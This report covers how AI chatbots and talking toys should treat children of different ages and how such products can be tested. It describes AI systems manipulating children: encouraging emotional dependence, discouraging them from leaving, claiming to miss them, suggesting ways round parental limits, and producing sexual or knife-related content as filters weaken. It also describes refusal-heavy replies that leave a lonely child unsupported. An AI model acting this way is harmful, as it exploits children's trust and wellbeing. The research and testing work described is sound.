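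A chatbot can also give a child an idea she would not have had on her own. In the Australian survey, 4% of users said a chatbot had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. The same ability can make a chatbot more useful than an imaginary friend, since it can give a frightened child the number of a helpline she has never heard of. Research on imaginary companions does not help predict either outcome.

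The reassurance is therefore strongest for a child who makes up stories with a chatbot, has friends and can leave it alone for a week, and weakest for a lonely child who confides in one every night. To an onlooker, the lonely child may seem much like a child with an invisible friend. But we can't learn much about her from studies of imaginary companions, because the children in those studies could keep their imaginary friends for as long as they liked.

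In November 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended conversations for users under 18 on a date the company chose. Interviews before and after that date could have shown how many were upset for a day, how many moved to another chatbot and how many went back to their friends.

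## How a chatbot should behave with children of different ages

Researchers know more about what children believe about chatbots than about which replies benefit them. Most of the advice in this table is therefore a judgement, and the last column shows how well the evidence supports it.

| Age | What children tend to attribute to a chatbot | Main risk | Behaviour this suggests | Strength of evidence |
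|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | Knowing, seeing, hearing and often feelings, though some of this may be pretence | Believing what it says about itself; losing control of her own game | Play along and let the child lead; never claim to miss or love her; assume she needs an adult nearby | Weak: few chatbot studies, mostly of first meetings |
| 6–8 | Thinking and sometimes feelings; may suppose that a programmed machine can choose | Trusting it too readily, with facts and with secrets | Say simply that it is a program and who can read what she tells it | Moderate on beliefs, weak on which replies help |
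| 9–12 | Often a program that might also have feelings | Taking worries to it instead of to a person | Be kind without claiming to care; help the child plan whom to tell | Moderate on beliefs about robots, weak on dependency |
| 13–17 | Usually a program, but one that can seem to understand them | Emotional dependency, including romantic attachment | Claim no special closeness; make leaving easy; bring in people when something is serious | Moderate on what they prefer, weak on what harms them |

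The age boundaries are rough, though one experiment supports a change at around seven or eight. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, introduced 287 children aged six to nine to identical-looking robots, describing one as able to think and perceive, another as having social and emotional abilities, and another as having bodily ones. Between the ages of seven and eight, children began to trust the thinking robot over the emotional one on questions of fact, but not on social questions. A six-year-old who hears that a chatbot can think but not feel may be able to repeat this without treating the chatbot any differently.

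The advice about adult involvement for the youngest group is mostly a precaution. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, a researcher read each of Fluffo's replies before the five- and six-year-olds heard it, but nobody does this for an AI toy in a child's bedroom.

### Six choices, with sample replies

The remarks and replies below are invented illustrations, not quotations from children or products.

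| Design choice | A child's remark | Poor reply | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming feelings or friendship | "Did you miss me?" (age 7) | "So much! I was lonely all night." | "No, I don't wait for you when you're away. What happened at school?" |
| Reminding the child that it is a machine | "You're the only one who gets me." (age 14) | "Reminder: I am an AI, not a person." | "Some things are easier to type than to say. But I'm a program, and I can't sit with you at lunch. Who has come closest to getting it?" |
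| Joining pretend play | "Shh, the dragon's asleep!" (age 4) | "I can't see a dragon. I'm an AI." | "Shh! Do we tiptoe past, or leave him a snack?" |
| Remembering personal details | "Do you remember my secret?" (age 8) | "Of course! I'll never tell anyone." | "I have a note that you're scared of swimming. Your dad can read my notes. Shall I keep it or delete it?" |
| Ending a conversation | "I have to go to dinner." (age 10) | "Already? I was just about to tell you something amazing!" | "Enjoy it. We stopped where the ship reached the island." |
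| Sending the child to a trusted adult | "A boy keeps hitting me. Don't tell." (age 9) | "I promise. You can always talk to me." | "He shouldn't be doing that, and it isn't your fault. A grown-up needs to help stop it. Who could you tell today? We can work out what to say." |

The better replies are at least as kind as the poor ones, which matters for children's trust. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that mean or dismissive personas reduce that trust, and suggests that younger students find a chatbot trustworthy partly because it is warm and kind. A kind answer can still be wrong, so a chatbot that is kind to a seven-year-old also needs to be accurate.

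### Kindness without claims of closeness

*I am here for you*, by University of Denver psychologist Pilyoung Kim and her colleagues, reports an experiment on this choice with 284 American parent-child pairs, the children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two conversations, in random order, in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. One chatbot has a relational style and says things like "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other has what the researchers call a transparent style. It mentions that AI doesn't experience feelings, avoids saying "I", and talks about what many students find. Both encourage the student to speak to the group.

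Some participants wanted neither chatbot or were unsure. Among the remaining adolescents, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Only about 35 adolescents chose the transparent chatbot, not many more than the 27 who wanted neither. Parents choosing for their child were more cautious, but 53% still preferred the relational chatbot, compared with 29% who preferred the transparent one.

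| Adolescents' average rating, from 1 to 5 | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and her colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, so a company could drop the relational language with little loss of helpfulness. That is doubtful because the gap in helpfulness ratings was larger than the gap in trust ratings, yet only the trust gap was statistically significant.

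The researchers adjusted for other characteristics of the adolescents in their test, and a difference that is not statistically significant does not prove that the two styles are equal. Dropping the relational language may have a modest downside.

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot tended to have worse family relationships, more stress and more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent chatbot. On scales where the average is 50 and most people score between 40 and 60, they averaged 46.6 against 51.9 for family relationships, 55.8 against 51.6 for stress, and 51.3 against 44.9 for anxiety. Their friendships were worse than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots, but their depressive symptoms did not differ significantly. These are group averages, one of the groups was small, and many contented adolescents also chose the relational chatbot.

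The experiment cannot show which part of the relational style appealed to adolescents. The relational chatbot was warmer, spoke as "I", praised the student and promised to be there, while the other was fairly impersonal. Kim and her colleagues acknowledge that differences in warmth may have contributed. It would help to test a third conversation in which the chatbot is warm and speaks as "I" but never claims to care. If adolescents liked it nearly as much as the relational one, companies would have little justification for making chatbots that claim to care.

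In an interview with the organisation Children and Screens, Kim suggests making the transparent style the default unless a product absolutely needs social cues. She says some of the adolescents who chose the transparent chatbot found the other one "too creepy". Her default is sensible for what a chatbot says about having feelings, but a chatbot for children does not need to sound like the transparent one in her experiment.

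Reading a conversation is also different from having one every day, and the best evidence on repeated use comes from adults. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that sought a relationship to different degrees. They varied the degree by changing numbers inside the model as it ran, which gave finer control than written instructions. Participants talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

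On a 100-point scale, the relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Yet people who used them felt sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points), saw the chatbot as more of a friend (14 points) and believed somewhat more strongly that AI is actually conscious (5 points). Their emotional and social health was no better. Attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking versions, because the most effusive ones put people off. A company that makes its most effusive character less so could make it more attractive without making it safer. Children may respond differently, but the trial found no evidence that claims of friendship do lasting good.

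### What reminders change

Reminding a child that a chatbot is a machine could change what she believes about it, how attached she feels to it, or neither. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues tested for both effects with 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020). Each child spent about 12 minutes with a small humanoid robot that told a story, danced and played a guessing game. An adult interrupted 14 times. She told half of the children about the robot's limits, for instance that somebody had put the story into its computer beforehand, and told the other half unrelated things, such as which creatures appear in fairy tales. The robot said the same things to every child.

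The explanations had a large effect on what the children believed about the robot. On a five-point scale, children who heard them rated the robot 1.8 for being alive, compared with 3.0 in the other group. They also rated it less human-like, even on a questionnaire whose wording did not closely match the explanations. They trusted it less, at 3.9 compared with 4.3, but felt about as close to it, at 3.8 compared with 3.9, even after learning that it had no feelings.

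In *Transparent robots* (2023), a follow-up study of 276 children aged eight to ten, the robot described its own limits to some of the children. This time both trust and closeness fell. Children may take "I have no feelings" as a rebuff when the robot itself says it, or the larger study may have detected a small effect that the first one missed. However, University of Amsterdam (2021) quotes van Straten's conclusion that children may consider robots potential friends whatever they know about the robots' limitations. She sees this as good news, because designers may not have to deceive children to give them the benefits of such a relationship.

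Neither experiment involved a chatbot built on a large language model, a child under eight or a second meeting. Neither studied a lonely child late at night, the case that worries Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which they argue that compulsory reminders will do little for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, and may deepen the distress of those who are already isolated. They think the harm probably depends on the subject of the conversation, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. They have no experiment to show this, and they call for research on how reminders affect emotional dependence (Michigan State University, 2026).

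Posts by young people support the first half of their argument. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers. Some posters felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and distress, so the sample can't show how common these feelings are.

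A reminder that nobody is there is therefore most useful to a child who is mistaken about the chatbot, such as an eight-year-old who thinks it waits for her. A 15-year-old who already knows what the chatbot is needs help finding somebody to talk to, and the reminder could be unkind.

### Honesty in the middle of a game

Suppose a four-year-old serves her talking toy a cup of imaginary tea. If the toy says that it can't drink, it is being honest but spoils the game, as Gabbo did when it refused an imaginary present. If it slurps and asks for more sugar, it is no more dishonest than an actor playing a wolf. But the child may not know that the toy is pretending, whereas a theatre audience knows that the actor is.

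A chatbot could signal pretence the way children do with each other, by saying "Let's pretend I'm a hungry bear" before the game and "That was a good game. I'm the talking toy again" afterwards. It would then not need to interrupt the game every few minutes.

If a toy says "let's pretend" before playing a hungry bear, a child can learn that the bear's hunger is pretend, but not whether the toy itself has feelings. The signal may even mislead her. If the toy then says "I missed you" without saying "let's pretend" first, she could reasonably conclude that it really did miss her. Signalling pretence therefore works only if the chatbot makes no claims to feelings outside the game.

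Young children may also miss the signal that a chatbot has switched from a story to serious talk. The preschoolers in Gelman and colleagues' interviews moved easily between serious and playful answers, even with an adult in front of them. The robot experiments tested plain statements of fact, so they do not show whether a three-year-old would notice a toy making that switch.

The child's own words are a better cue. The chatbot can stay in the story until she steps out of it with a question like "Are you *really* hungry?" It should then answer truthfully and offer to go back to the game: "No, I'm a toy with a computer, so I never get hungry. Does the bear want more tea?"

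A child may also say something serious during pretend play, such as that the teddy is hiding because Daddy gets angry. She may be repeating a cartoon, or telling the toy about her home in the only way she can. The chatbot should not ignore the remark, but a sudden official warning could silence her. It could gently ask whether that ever happens to her too, and suggest a grown-up who could help. An unsupervised toy is poorly equipped to judge her answer, which is another reason to have an adult nearby.

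### "Do you have feelings?"

It is hard to write a truthful answer for a child who asks whether a chatbot has feelings, because developers disagree. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, October 2026) reports that Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. A flat "no" fits Suleyman's view but expresses more certainty than Anthropic claims to have. "Nobody knows" fits Anthropic's view, but a five-year-old could easily take it to mean that the chatbot might be sad.

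The disagreement about machine consciousness does not affect most of what a young child wants to know, such as whether the toy gets lonely on the shelf. In the usual design, the model does no work on her conversation until she speaks to it again, so the toy can say that it wasn't waiting for her. It might tell a five-year-old, "I'm a computer program. I don't have feelings like yours, and you don't have to look after me." Some children may take "like yours" to mean that it has feelings of another kind, which makes it more important to tell them that they don't have to keep the toy company.

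A 14-year-old can cope with hearing that experts disagree. The chatbot could tell her that it is a program, that some experts are sure such programs feel nothing and others are unsure, and that what it says about itself can't settle the question because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing. It should add that she owes it nothing for talking to her. The two answers differ in detail, but the chatbot would not have to take either back when the younger child grows up.

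### Memory, goodbyes and getting help

Kim lists remembering earlier conversations among the features that make a chatbot seem human. Children seem to treat memory as a test of friendship. Jayathilake and Ma found that some check whether a chatbot remembers past details and get frustrated when it doesn't. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people clearly noticed when the model had access to earlier conversations, but this had mostly small effects or none. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (3 points), but its style had a much larger effect. Relationship-seeking versions seemed to remember people even without access to earlier conversations.

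Privacy is therefore a better reason than attachment to limit what a chatbot stores, especially after the sale of Character.AI put users' conversations up for sale. A toy can store the dragon's name to continue a story without keeping a note about a child's parents arguing. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users control what a companion stores. That suits a teenager, but a five-year-old can't manage a list of notes, so her chatbot should store very little unless a parent chooses otherwise.

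A chatbot's goodbye should be short and friendly. At the end of Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their chatbot. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. A young child may also take an unexplained ending as dislike, as one four-year-old did with the storytelling robot ELLA. A toy with a time limit could say there is time for one more page and then stop at a natural place in the story.

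Telling a parent is often the right advice for a child who needs help, but Kim's results suggest that it will not suit every child, because the adolescents who most liked the relational chatbot tended to have worse relationships at home. Some of them would be very reluctant to tell a parent, and a few need help because of a parent. Asking "Who could you tell?" and suggesting a teacher, a relative or a helpline works in more cases than naming one person. The chatbot should also help the child plan what to say, so that she does not feel it is getting rid of her. If the child is in immediate danger, it should give emergency contacts at once.

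### Company rules

In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under these principles, a model should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, encourage support from people offline, and treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults. In January 2026 the company began to estimate which ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as the age of the account and the times of day it is active. If the signals are inconclusive, the system applies the under-18 protections.

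Other developers set different age limits. Anthropic has limited its Claude app to adults, Google has offered Gemini to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts, and Character.AI has ended open-ended conversations for under-18s.

These age limits are not much use for a five-year-old with a toy. OpenAI wrote its principles for teenagers, although Curio built its toy Gabbo on an OpenAI model. A toymaker has to write its own rules for younger children, but the age on the box is a better guide to the user's age than what an app can infer from how somebody types.

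### California's laws

California's SB 243 came into force on 1 January 2026. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) calls it the first American statute aimed at companion chatbots, which the law defines partly by their ability to sustain a relationship over many conversations. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. AP's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI* (2025) reports that the law also requires reminders that the chatbot is not human, shown to minors every three hours. New York asks companies for reminders too, according to WUWM (2026).

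A notice every three hours does little to help the youngest or the oldest children. A five-year-old who plays for twenty minutes before bed will seldom see the notice and can't read it. A teenager who has been confiding in a chatbot for three hours already knows it's a chatbot, and the notice may arrive at the worst moment.

On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have prohibited offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence or engage in sexually explicit conversation, among other harms (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025). Newsom objected that the bill was so broad that it might in effect ban children from using such chatbots, and promised to work on further legislation in 2026 (DLA Piper, 2025). Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed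 the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. Some industry groups had come to support SB 243 as the milder alternative, while others opposed both bills (Tech Policy Press, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*).

Newsom signed further legislation, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It requires companies either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*), so a company can no longer avoid its duties by not asking users their age. The bills he signed that day also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

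### Bans and age-adapted design

The argument over AB 1064 depended on the word "foreseeably". A language model can produce almost any sentence, so a company could hardly prove that its chatbot would never say something harmful to a child. Newsom was probably right that a strict reading would have kept most companion chatbots away from children. The bill's supporters could answer that people hold other children's products to the same strict standard, and that a company that can't make a companion safe for a 12-year-old shouldn't sell her one.

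A ban is simple and does not depend on a company getting thousands of replies right. It is also easy to get round, as a 14-year-old did on Character.AI by giving a false age, and it may push teenagers towards general-purpose assistants that fall outside any rule on companions. Some teenagers would lose a place to rehearse a difficult conversation or find a helpline. Age-adapted design keeps those benefits, but the company must know roughly how old a child is, which may mean collecting more information about her. The company must also give up some of the chatbot behaviour that keeps her coming back.

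Preschoolers would not lose much if toys that present themselves as friends disappeared, since there is little evidence that such toys teach them anything and they have other things to play with. Teenagers already use chatbots for homework and will encounter them as adults, so a complete ban would be hard to enforce and would deprive them of more.

Lawmakers could also ban particular behaviour instead of whole products. For example, they could forbid chatbots from telling a child that they miss her, promising to keep her secrets or trying to stop her leaving. This rule would cover toys, companion apps and homework assistants, but would still allow a toy to pretend to be a hungry bear.

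## How to test products that children use

*AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (Daily Voice, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent testing shows they are safe. Ten days later, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reported that Amazon was removing many of these toys and planning strict controls on new ones. A shop that does this needs a test that can distinguish safe toys from unsafe ones, and so does a government that forbids chatbots from saying they missed a child.

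At present, either adults pose as children to test a product, or researchers give a language model fixed prompts and score its replies automatically.

### Adults posing as children

For Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), researchers talked to three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, through accounts set to ages 6 to 13. They asked prepared questions and played freely, and judged 27% of the toys' replies inappropriate for children. In the organisation's poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys reported that the toy had ever said something inappropriate. Common Sense Media concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents report.

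The two figures aren't comparable. The 27% is the share of replies that were bad when adults deliberately raised difficult subjects, while the 4% is the share of parents who noticed at least one bad reply in ordinary use. The 4% is probably too low, since a third of the parents were unsure. But a child who mostly asks for dinosaur jokes is unlikely to get bad replies as often as 27% of the time.

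The assessment's firmest advice is that children aged five and under should not have these toys, though none of its test accounts was set to that age. The advice may well be right, but it depends on the claim that children this young can't reliably tell AI from real people, and adults can't check that claim by talking to a toy.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested four AI toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). Two of them at times discouraged the testers from leaving, and one brought up sexual ideas that the testers had not mentioned. The group tested seven toys in 2026. Daily Voice reports that FoloToy's Kumma bear, which had talked at length about sex the year before, now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo's plastic bunny gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, and a stuffed panda from GoLabs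 listed ten places to look for knives. The filters on the bunny and the panda became less reliable as conversations went on, so a tester who asked only one question might have passed both toys.

Repeating a test can also show whether a company's new protections work. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, describes running the same prompts before and after OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers on 18 August 2026, with more than 4,000 prompts in all. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. It also still talked like a friend to testers who treated it like a person, although OpenAI's rules are meant to prevent this. The institute takes some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, but says that it alone decides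 what it publishes.

Its testers checked the alerts that parents can receive about dangerous conversations if they link their account to a teenager's. No alert arrived when the testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Another tester who opened a new account for every session would conclude that the alerts never work, and one who used only old accounts would miss that they can fail when a teenager mentions suicide for the first time.

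### Fixed prompts and automatic scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. It lets researchers compare many models cheaply. Another language model, called the judge, usually does the scoring.

The first benchmarks about children mostly tested refusal. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) checked whether six models refused unsafe questions from children. The results varied considerably between models and between system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) treated younger children and teenagers separately. *SproutBench* (2025) widened the aim from avoiding risks to supporting healthy development. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) replaced single prompts with conversations between a model and a simulated child.

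Several larger efforts followed in 2026. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested how well models answer primary-school children. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) focused on early signs of danger, such as a reply that deepens a child's dependence. *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* (Herlin) gives results from KORA, a public benchmark. Cohere Labs' *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* is unusual because it is about very young children.

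| Source | Date | Ages | Material | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khoo and colleagues | March 2025 | Minors in general | Unsafe questions, put to six models | Refusal |
| Jiao and colleagues | June 2025 | 7–12 and 13–17 | 200 hostile or unsafe prompts | Safe refusal |
| *SproutBench* | August 2025 | Children and adolescents | 20 types of safety problem | Safety, fit with age, social value |
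| Murali and colleagues | October 2025 | Four stages of development | 1,200 simulated conversations | Whether safety holds up across the stages |
| Arif and colleagues | May 2026 | 7–11 | 500 prompts and 100 five-turn scenarios | Six qualities, each from 1 to 5 |
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | June 2026 | Minors in general | 500 single prompts | Share of unacceptable replies |
| Herlin | 2026 | 7–9, 10–12 and 13–17 | Three-turn conversations with 32 models | Failing, adequate or exemplary |
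| Cohere Labs | 2026 | Young children | 2,312 prompts in 23 languages | Ratings by language-model judges |

Krishna-Kumar and colleagues report that models' failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The later GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4 overall, but still failed 44% of the prompts about emotional dependency and 56% of those about treating AI as human, compared with 17% and 7% for Claude Fable 5. In one prompt, a lonely child whose parents have taken away the phone begs a chatbot not to pull away. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, suggested using a library computer or a borrowed laptop and promised, "I'll be waiting every single time."

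Only four of the twelve risk areas in that benchmark concern children using AI. The rest concern people who use AI to harm children, so the scores in the first four are more useful than the overall score to a parent choosing a chatbot for a ten-year-old. The scores may also be biased towards Claude models, which did well, because Claude Opus 4.6 is one of the judges and its ratings carry 70% of the weight. But the researchers chose the weights to match human ratings, and GPT-5.4 finished last despite also being a judge, so bias probably doesn't explain Claude's lead, though it would take a larger set of human ratings to settle the question.

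The benchmark also rewards refusal. When the researchers scored a hypothetical model that answered every prompt with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request," it passed 99.9% of the time. They acknowledge that they measure only whether a model helps when it shouldn't. But if a girl tells a chatbot that nobody likes her and it replies with that refusal, she is treated much like the five-year-old who told Gabbo that she loved it.

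Arif and colleagues avoid this by scoring emotional support and suitability for the child's age as well as safety. When nothing in the prompt suggested that the user was a child, models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31 out of 5. When the instructions said the user was aged 7 to 11, every model scored above 3.8, and Qwen-3.6-27B reached 4.98. Quality often fell over five turns, mainly because models refused more and became less supportive. A filter for harmful content would not detect this decline. The researchers also examined 65 replies to children whom a parent or relative might be harming. About a quarter told the child to go to a parent or relative without excluding the one who might be harming them.

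### What the scores leave out

Herlin reports that scores rose by an average of 26 points when the system prompt gave the child's age. A toymaker can add such an instruction, a filter, or a character who claims to get lonely. A score for the underlying model is therefore a poor guide to how a particular toy behaves, and testers need to try the toy itself.

Some benchmarks cover friendship. In Herlin's results, models scored only 27% on handling children's attachment to them. The results also show almost no relation between a model's overall safety score and how well it avoids acting like a human companion (an R² of 0.01, where 1 would be a perfect relation). This is unsurprising, since the overall score combines 25 risks, many of them unrelated to companionship. A chatbot can therefore get a good overall score and still tell a seven-year-old that it missed her, so testers should report claims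 of friendship separately.

It is hard to detect with a single prompt whether a chatbot pressures a child to stay, because the child can only try to leave once a conversation is under way. These benchmarks treat pretend play mostly as a way to get round safety rules. That is a real danger, but a four-year-old who whispers that the dragon is asleep is also role-playing, and the six qualities that Arif and colleagues score do not include how well a chatbot joins in. None of these benchmarks can measure what a child comes to believe, because no child takes part.

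### Simulated children

A language model can play the child and respond to whatever the chatbot says, which a fixed prompt can't do. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* describes testing 11 apps this way, through the screens a real user would see. Of 1,144 conversations, 47% failed. One app told a simulated lonely ten-year-old, "I'd choose you every day. No judging, no leaving, ever."

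The simulated children are only roughly like real ones. Arif and colleagues asked three people to judge 100 questions from their simulated children. The judges rated 70% clearly child-like, 26% slightly off and 4% not child-like. The researchers had altered the model internally so that it would not refuse to play a child in a sensitive situation. Murali and colleagues compared their simulated children with CHILDES, a large collection of transcripts of real children's speech. This is a better check than adults' impressions, but children may talk differently to machines, as they did in the storytelling study by Li and colleagues.

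KORA acknowledges that its simulated child may not talk to AI as real children do. The mismatch is probably worst for preschoolers, whom KORA's age bands leave out. Simulated children also don't mumble, wander off or get interrupted by siblings, and typed conversations don't test speech recognition, which caused much of the trouble in the recordings of Gabbo.

Researchers could check how well simulated children substitute for real ones by having 50 real children of a given age and 50 simulated ones use the same harmless product, then comparing how often and in what ways it fails with each group. If the failures match, simulated children can do most of the routine testing for that age. Even then, they could only stand in for what children say. If a simulated child reports feeling attached to a toy, researchers should not count that as a case of attachment.

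### A test in three layers

A better test would combine the strengths of these methods and add real children where nothing else will do.

| What researchers test | Who talks to the product | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| The system's replies | Adults and simulated children | Share of 30-turn conversations with at least one failure |
| The child's beliefs | Children, in one supervised session | Attribution of feelings, adjusted for how children answer about a camera and a child |
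| Changes in reliance | Children at home, over several weeks | How often an upset child turns to the product before a person |

Running the scripted conversations first protects children, because a product that talks about knives in them should never reach the supervised session. These conversations are also quick to repeat, and testers should repeat them after every substantial change, since a company can change a toy's replies overnight with a software update. The home study is too slow to repeat that often, and makes most sense for products that remember children or present themselves as friends.

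### Replies in long conversations

Each script would run for 30 turns, each consisting of one remark from the child and one reply. It would include the moments that matter for the age band, such as a pretend game, a secret, a question about the toy's feelings and an attempt to leave. Testers would fix the wording of the child's remarks in those moments, so that they are the same for every product, and let a simulated child supply the rest. For a talking toy, they should play recorded speech, including unclear speech. They would score each reply against the behaviours already recommended for that age, and people would check a sample of the judge's decisions. People also disagree with each other. When a second parent rated 30 of the replies in Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' study, the two parents agreed 78% of the time.

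Test conversations need to be long because small failure rates add up. Suppose each reply has a 2% chance of failing, independent of the others. The chance that all 30 replies in a conversation are fine is 0.98^30, or about 0.55, so about 45% of conversations would have at least one failure. In a three-turn conversation, the length KORA uses for its model tests, the figure would be about 6%.

Real failures are unlikely to be independent. The same 2% of replies might all fall in one conversation in ten, perhaps because the filter often fails on a certain subject, and a child in one of those conversations would hear about six bad replies. If filters weaken over time, as they did in the panda and the bunny, a rate measured in the first few turns would underestimate failures in later ones. Testers should therefore count failures in whole conversations rather than calculate them from single replies.

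Testers need to repeat each script many times, because a chatbot can answer the same remark differently. KORA ran four conversations per risk with each app. If a fault affects one conversation in ten, four conversations will miss it about two-thirds of the time. Testers need about 300 conversations to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects one in a hundred.

### What the child believes afterwards

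In the supervised session, a child would use the product for perhaps 20 minutes with a parent nearby, and an interviewer would then ask whether the product can feel sad. If 70% of preschoolers said yes, that wouldn't show that most of them believe it, because young children tend to answer yes to yes-or-no questions whatever the subject (a yes-bias). They may not have understood the question, or they may think the adult wants a yes.

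To estimate the bias, the interviewer can ask the same question about a camera, which is a machine that gives children no reason to think it has feelings. She should also ask about another child, because some preschoolers will get even that question wrong. Say that 30% answer yes for the camera and 95% for the child. The adjusted score places the chatbot between the two:

(70 − 30) / (95 − 30) = 40 / 65, or about 62%.

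The answers about the chatbot are therefore 62% of the way from the answers about the camera to those about the child. This does not mean that 62% of the children believe the chatbot gets sad. The score is mainly useful for comparing products or groups of children. If 80% of children at another nursery said yes about a second chatbot and 60% said yes about the camera, the second chatbot's adjusted score would be 57%, which is lower than the first chatbot's even though the 80% might look worse.

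The adjustment assumes that children are equally prone to say yes about a camera and a chatbot. They may be more inclined to say yes about a cheerful character, particularly if they think they are still playing. The adjustment also magnifies random error. With three separate groups of 50 children, the margin of error around 62% would run from about 40% to 83%, so researchers could not distinguish most products with a small study.

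Several methods from research on imaginary companions would help distinguish what children believe from what they are pretending. Whenever a child answers yes, for example that the chatbot is sad, the interviewer should ask, "Really sad, or just pretend sad?" The order of the two options should vary between children, since some will repeat the last one they heard. The interviewer should also be someone who did not take part in the game, as Taylor's team recommended.

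A stuffed toy provides another comparison, as it did in the experiments with AIBO. Ideally it would be the same toy with the electronics switched off. If a girl says the silent bear is "just pretend" sad but the talking one is "really" sad, her answer depends at least partly on the talking.

Even if a child sincerely believes that the product has feelings, the product may not have caused that belief, because she may have held it before the test. Researchers should therefore randomly give half of the children a version that claims to have feelings and the other half a version that is just as friendly but makes no such claims. The Robovie study lacked this comparison.

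### Reliance over weeks

KORA says its short conversations miss bonds that form slowly, and Jayathilake and Ma list studies that follow children over time among the field's most pressing needs.

In a home study, researchers would randomly assign each child a talking toy or a silent version of it for eight weeks. Each evening, a parent would note whether the child had been upset and, if so, whom or what the child went to first. Suppose children go to the talking toy first on 10% of these occasions in the first week and 40% in the last. If the silent toy goes from 10% to 30%, the talking accounts for only 10 points of the 30-point increase, and the other 20 would have occurred with a silent toy too.

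To measure dependency, researchers would need to record whether a child turns to the toy for comfort, how much time she spends with other people, and how she copes with a planned weekend without the toy. Teenagers could answer brief questions on their phones, so researchers would not have to rely on what parents notice.

Researchers testing a toy should measure children's distress at being separated from it and withdrawal from friends or family, both of which Common Sense Media tells parents to watch for. They shouldn't count another sign on Common Sense Media's list, treating the toy as a real friend, because children treat ordinary stuffed animals and invisible friends the same way without coming to harm.

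Testers should keep parents' reports separate from the child's, as in the Oregon interviews, because parents may hear little of what a toy says in a bedroom. If a child says the toy asked her to stay but her mother has never heard it do so, testers can check the product's log.

### Consent, distress and privacy

A parent has to give permission for a young child to take part, but the child should agree too, after researchers explain the study in words she understands. She also needs an easy way to stop. A four-year-old may not tell an adult she doesn't know that she wants to go home, so researchers could give her a red card to hold up, and they should end the session if she goes quiet or keeps looking at the door.

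Studies of belief create a problem because half of the children will hear a toy say that it has feelings. Researchers can keep the claim mild ("I like playing with you") and avoid anything that would make a child feel responsible, such as "I'll be sad when you go." Afterwards they should explain to each child that the toy is a computer program and check that the child isn't worried about it. Only the adult testers and simulated children should be used to test questions about sex, drugs or self-harm.

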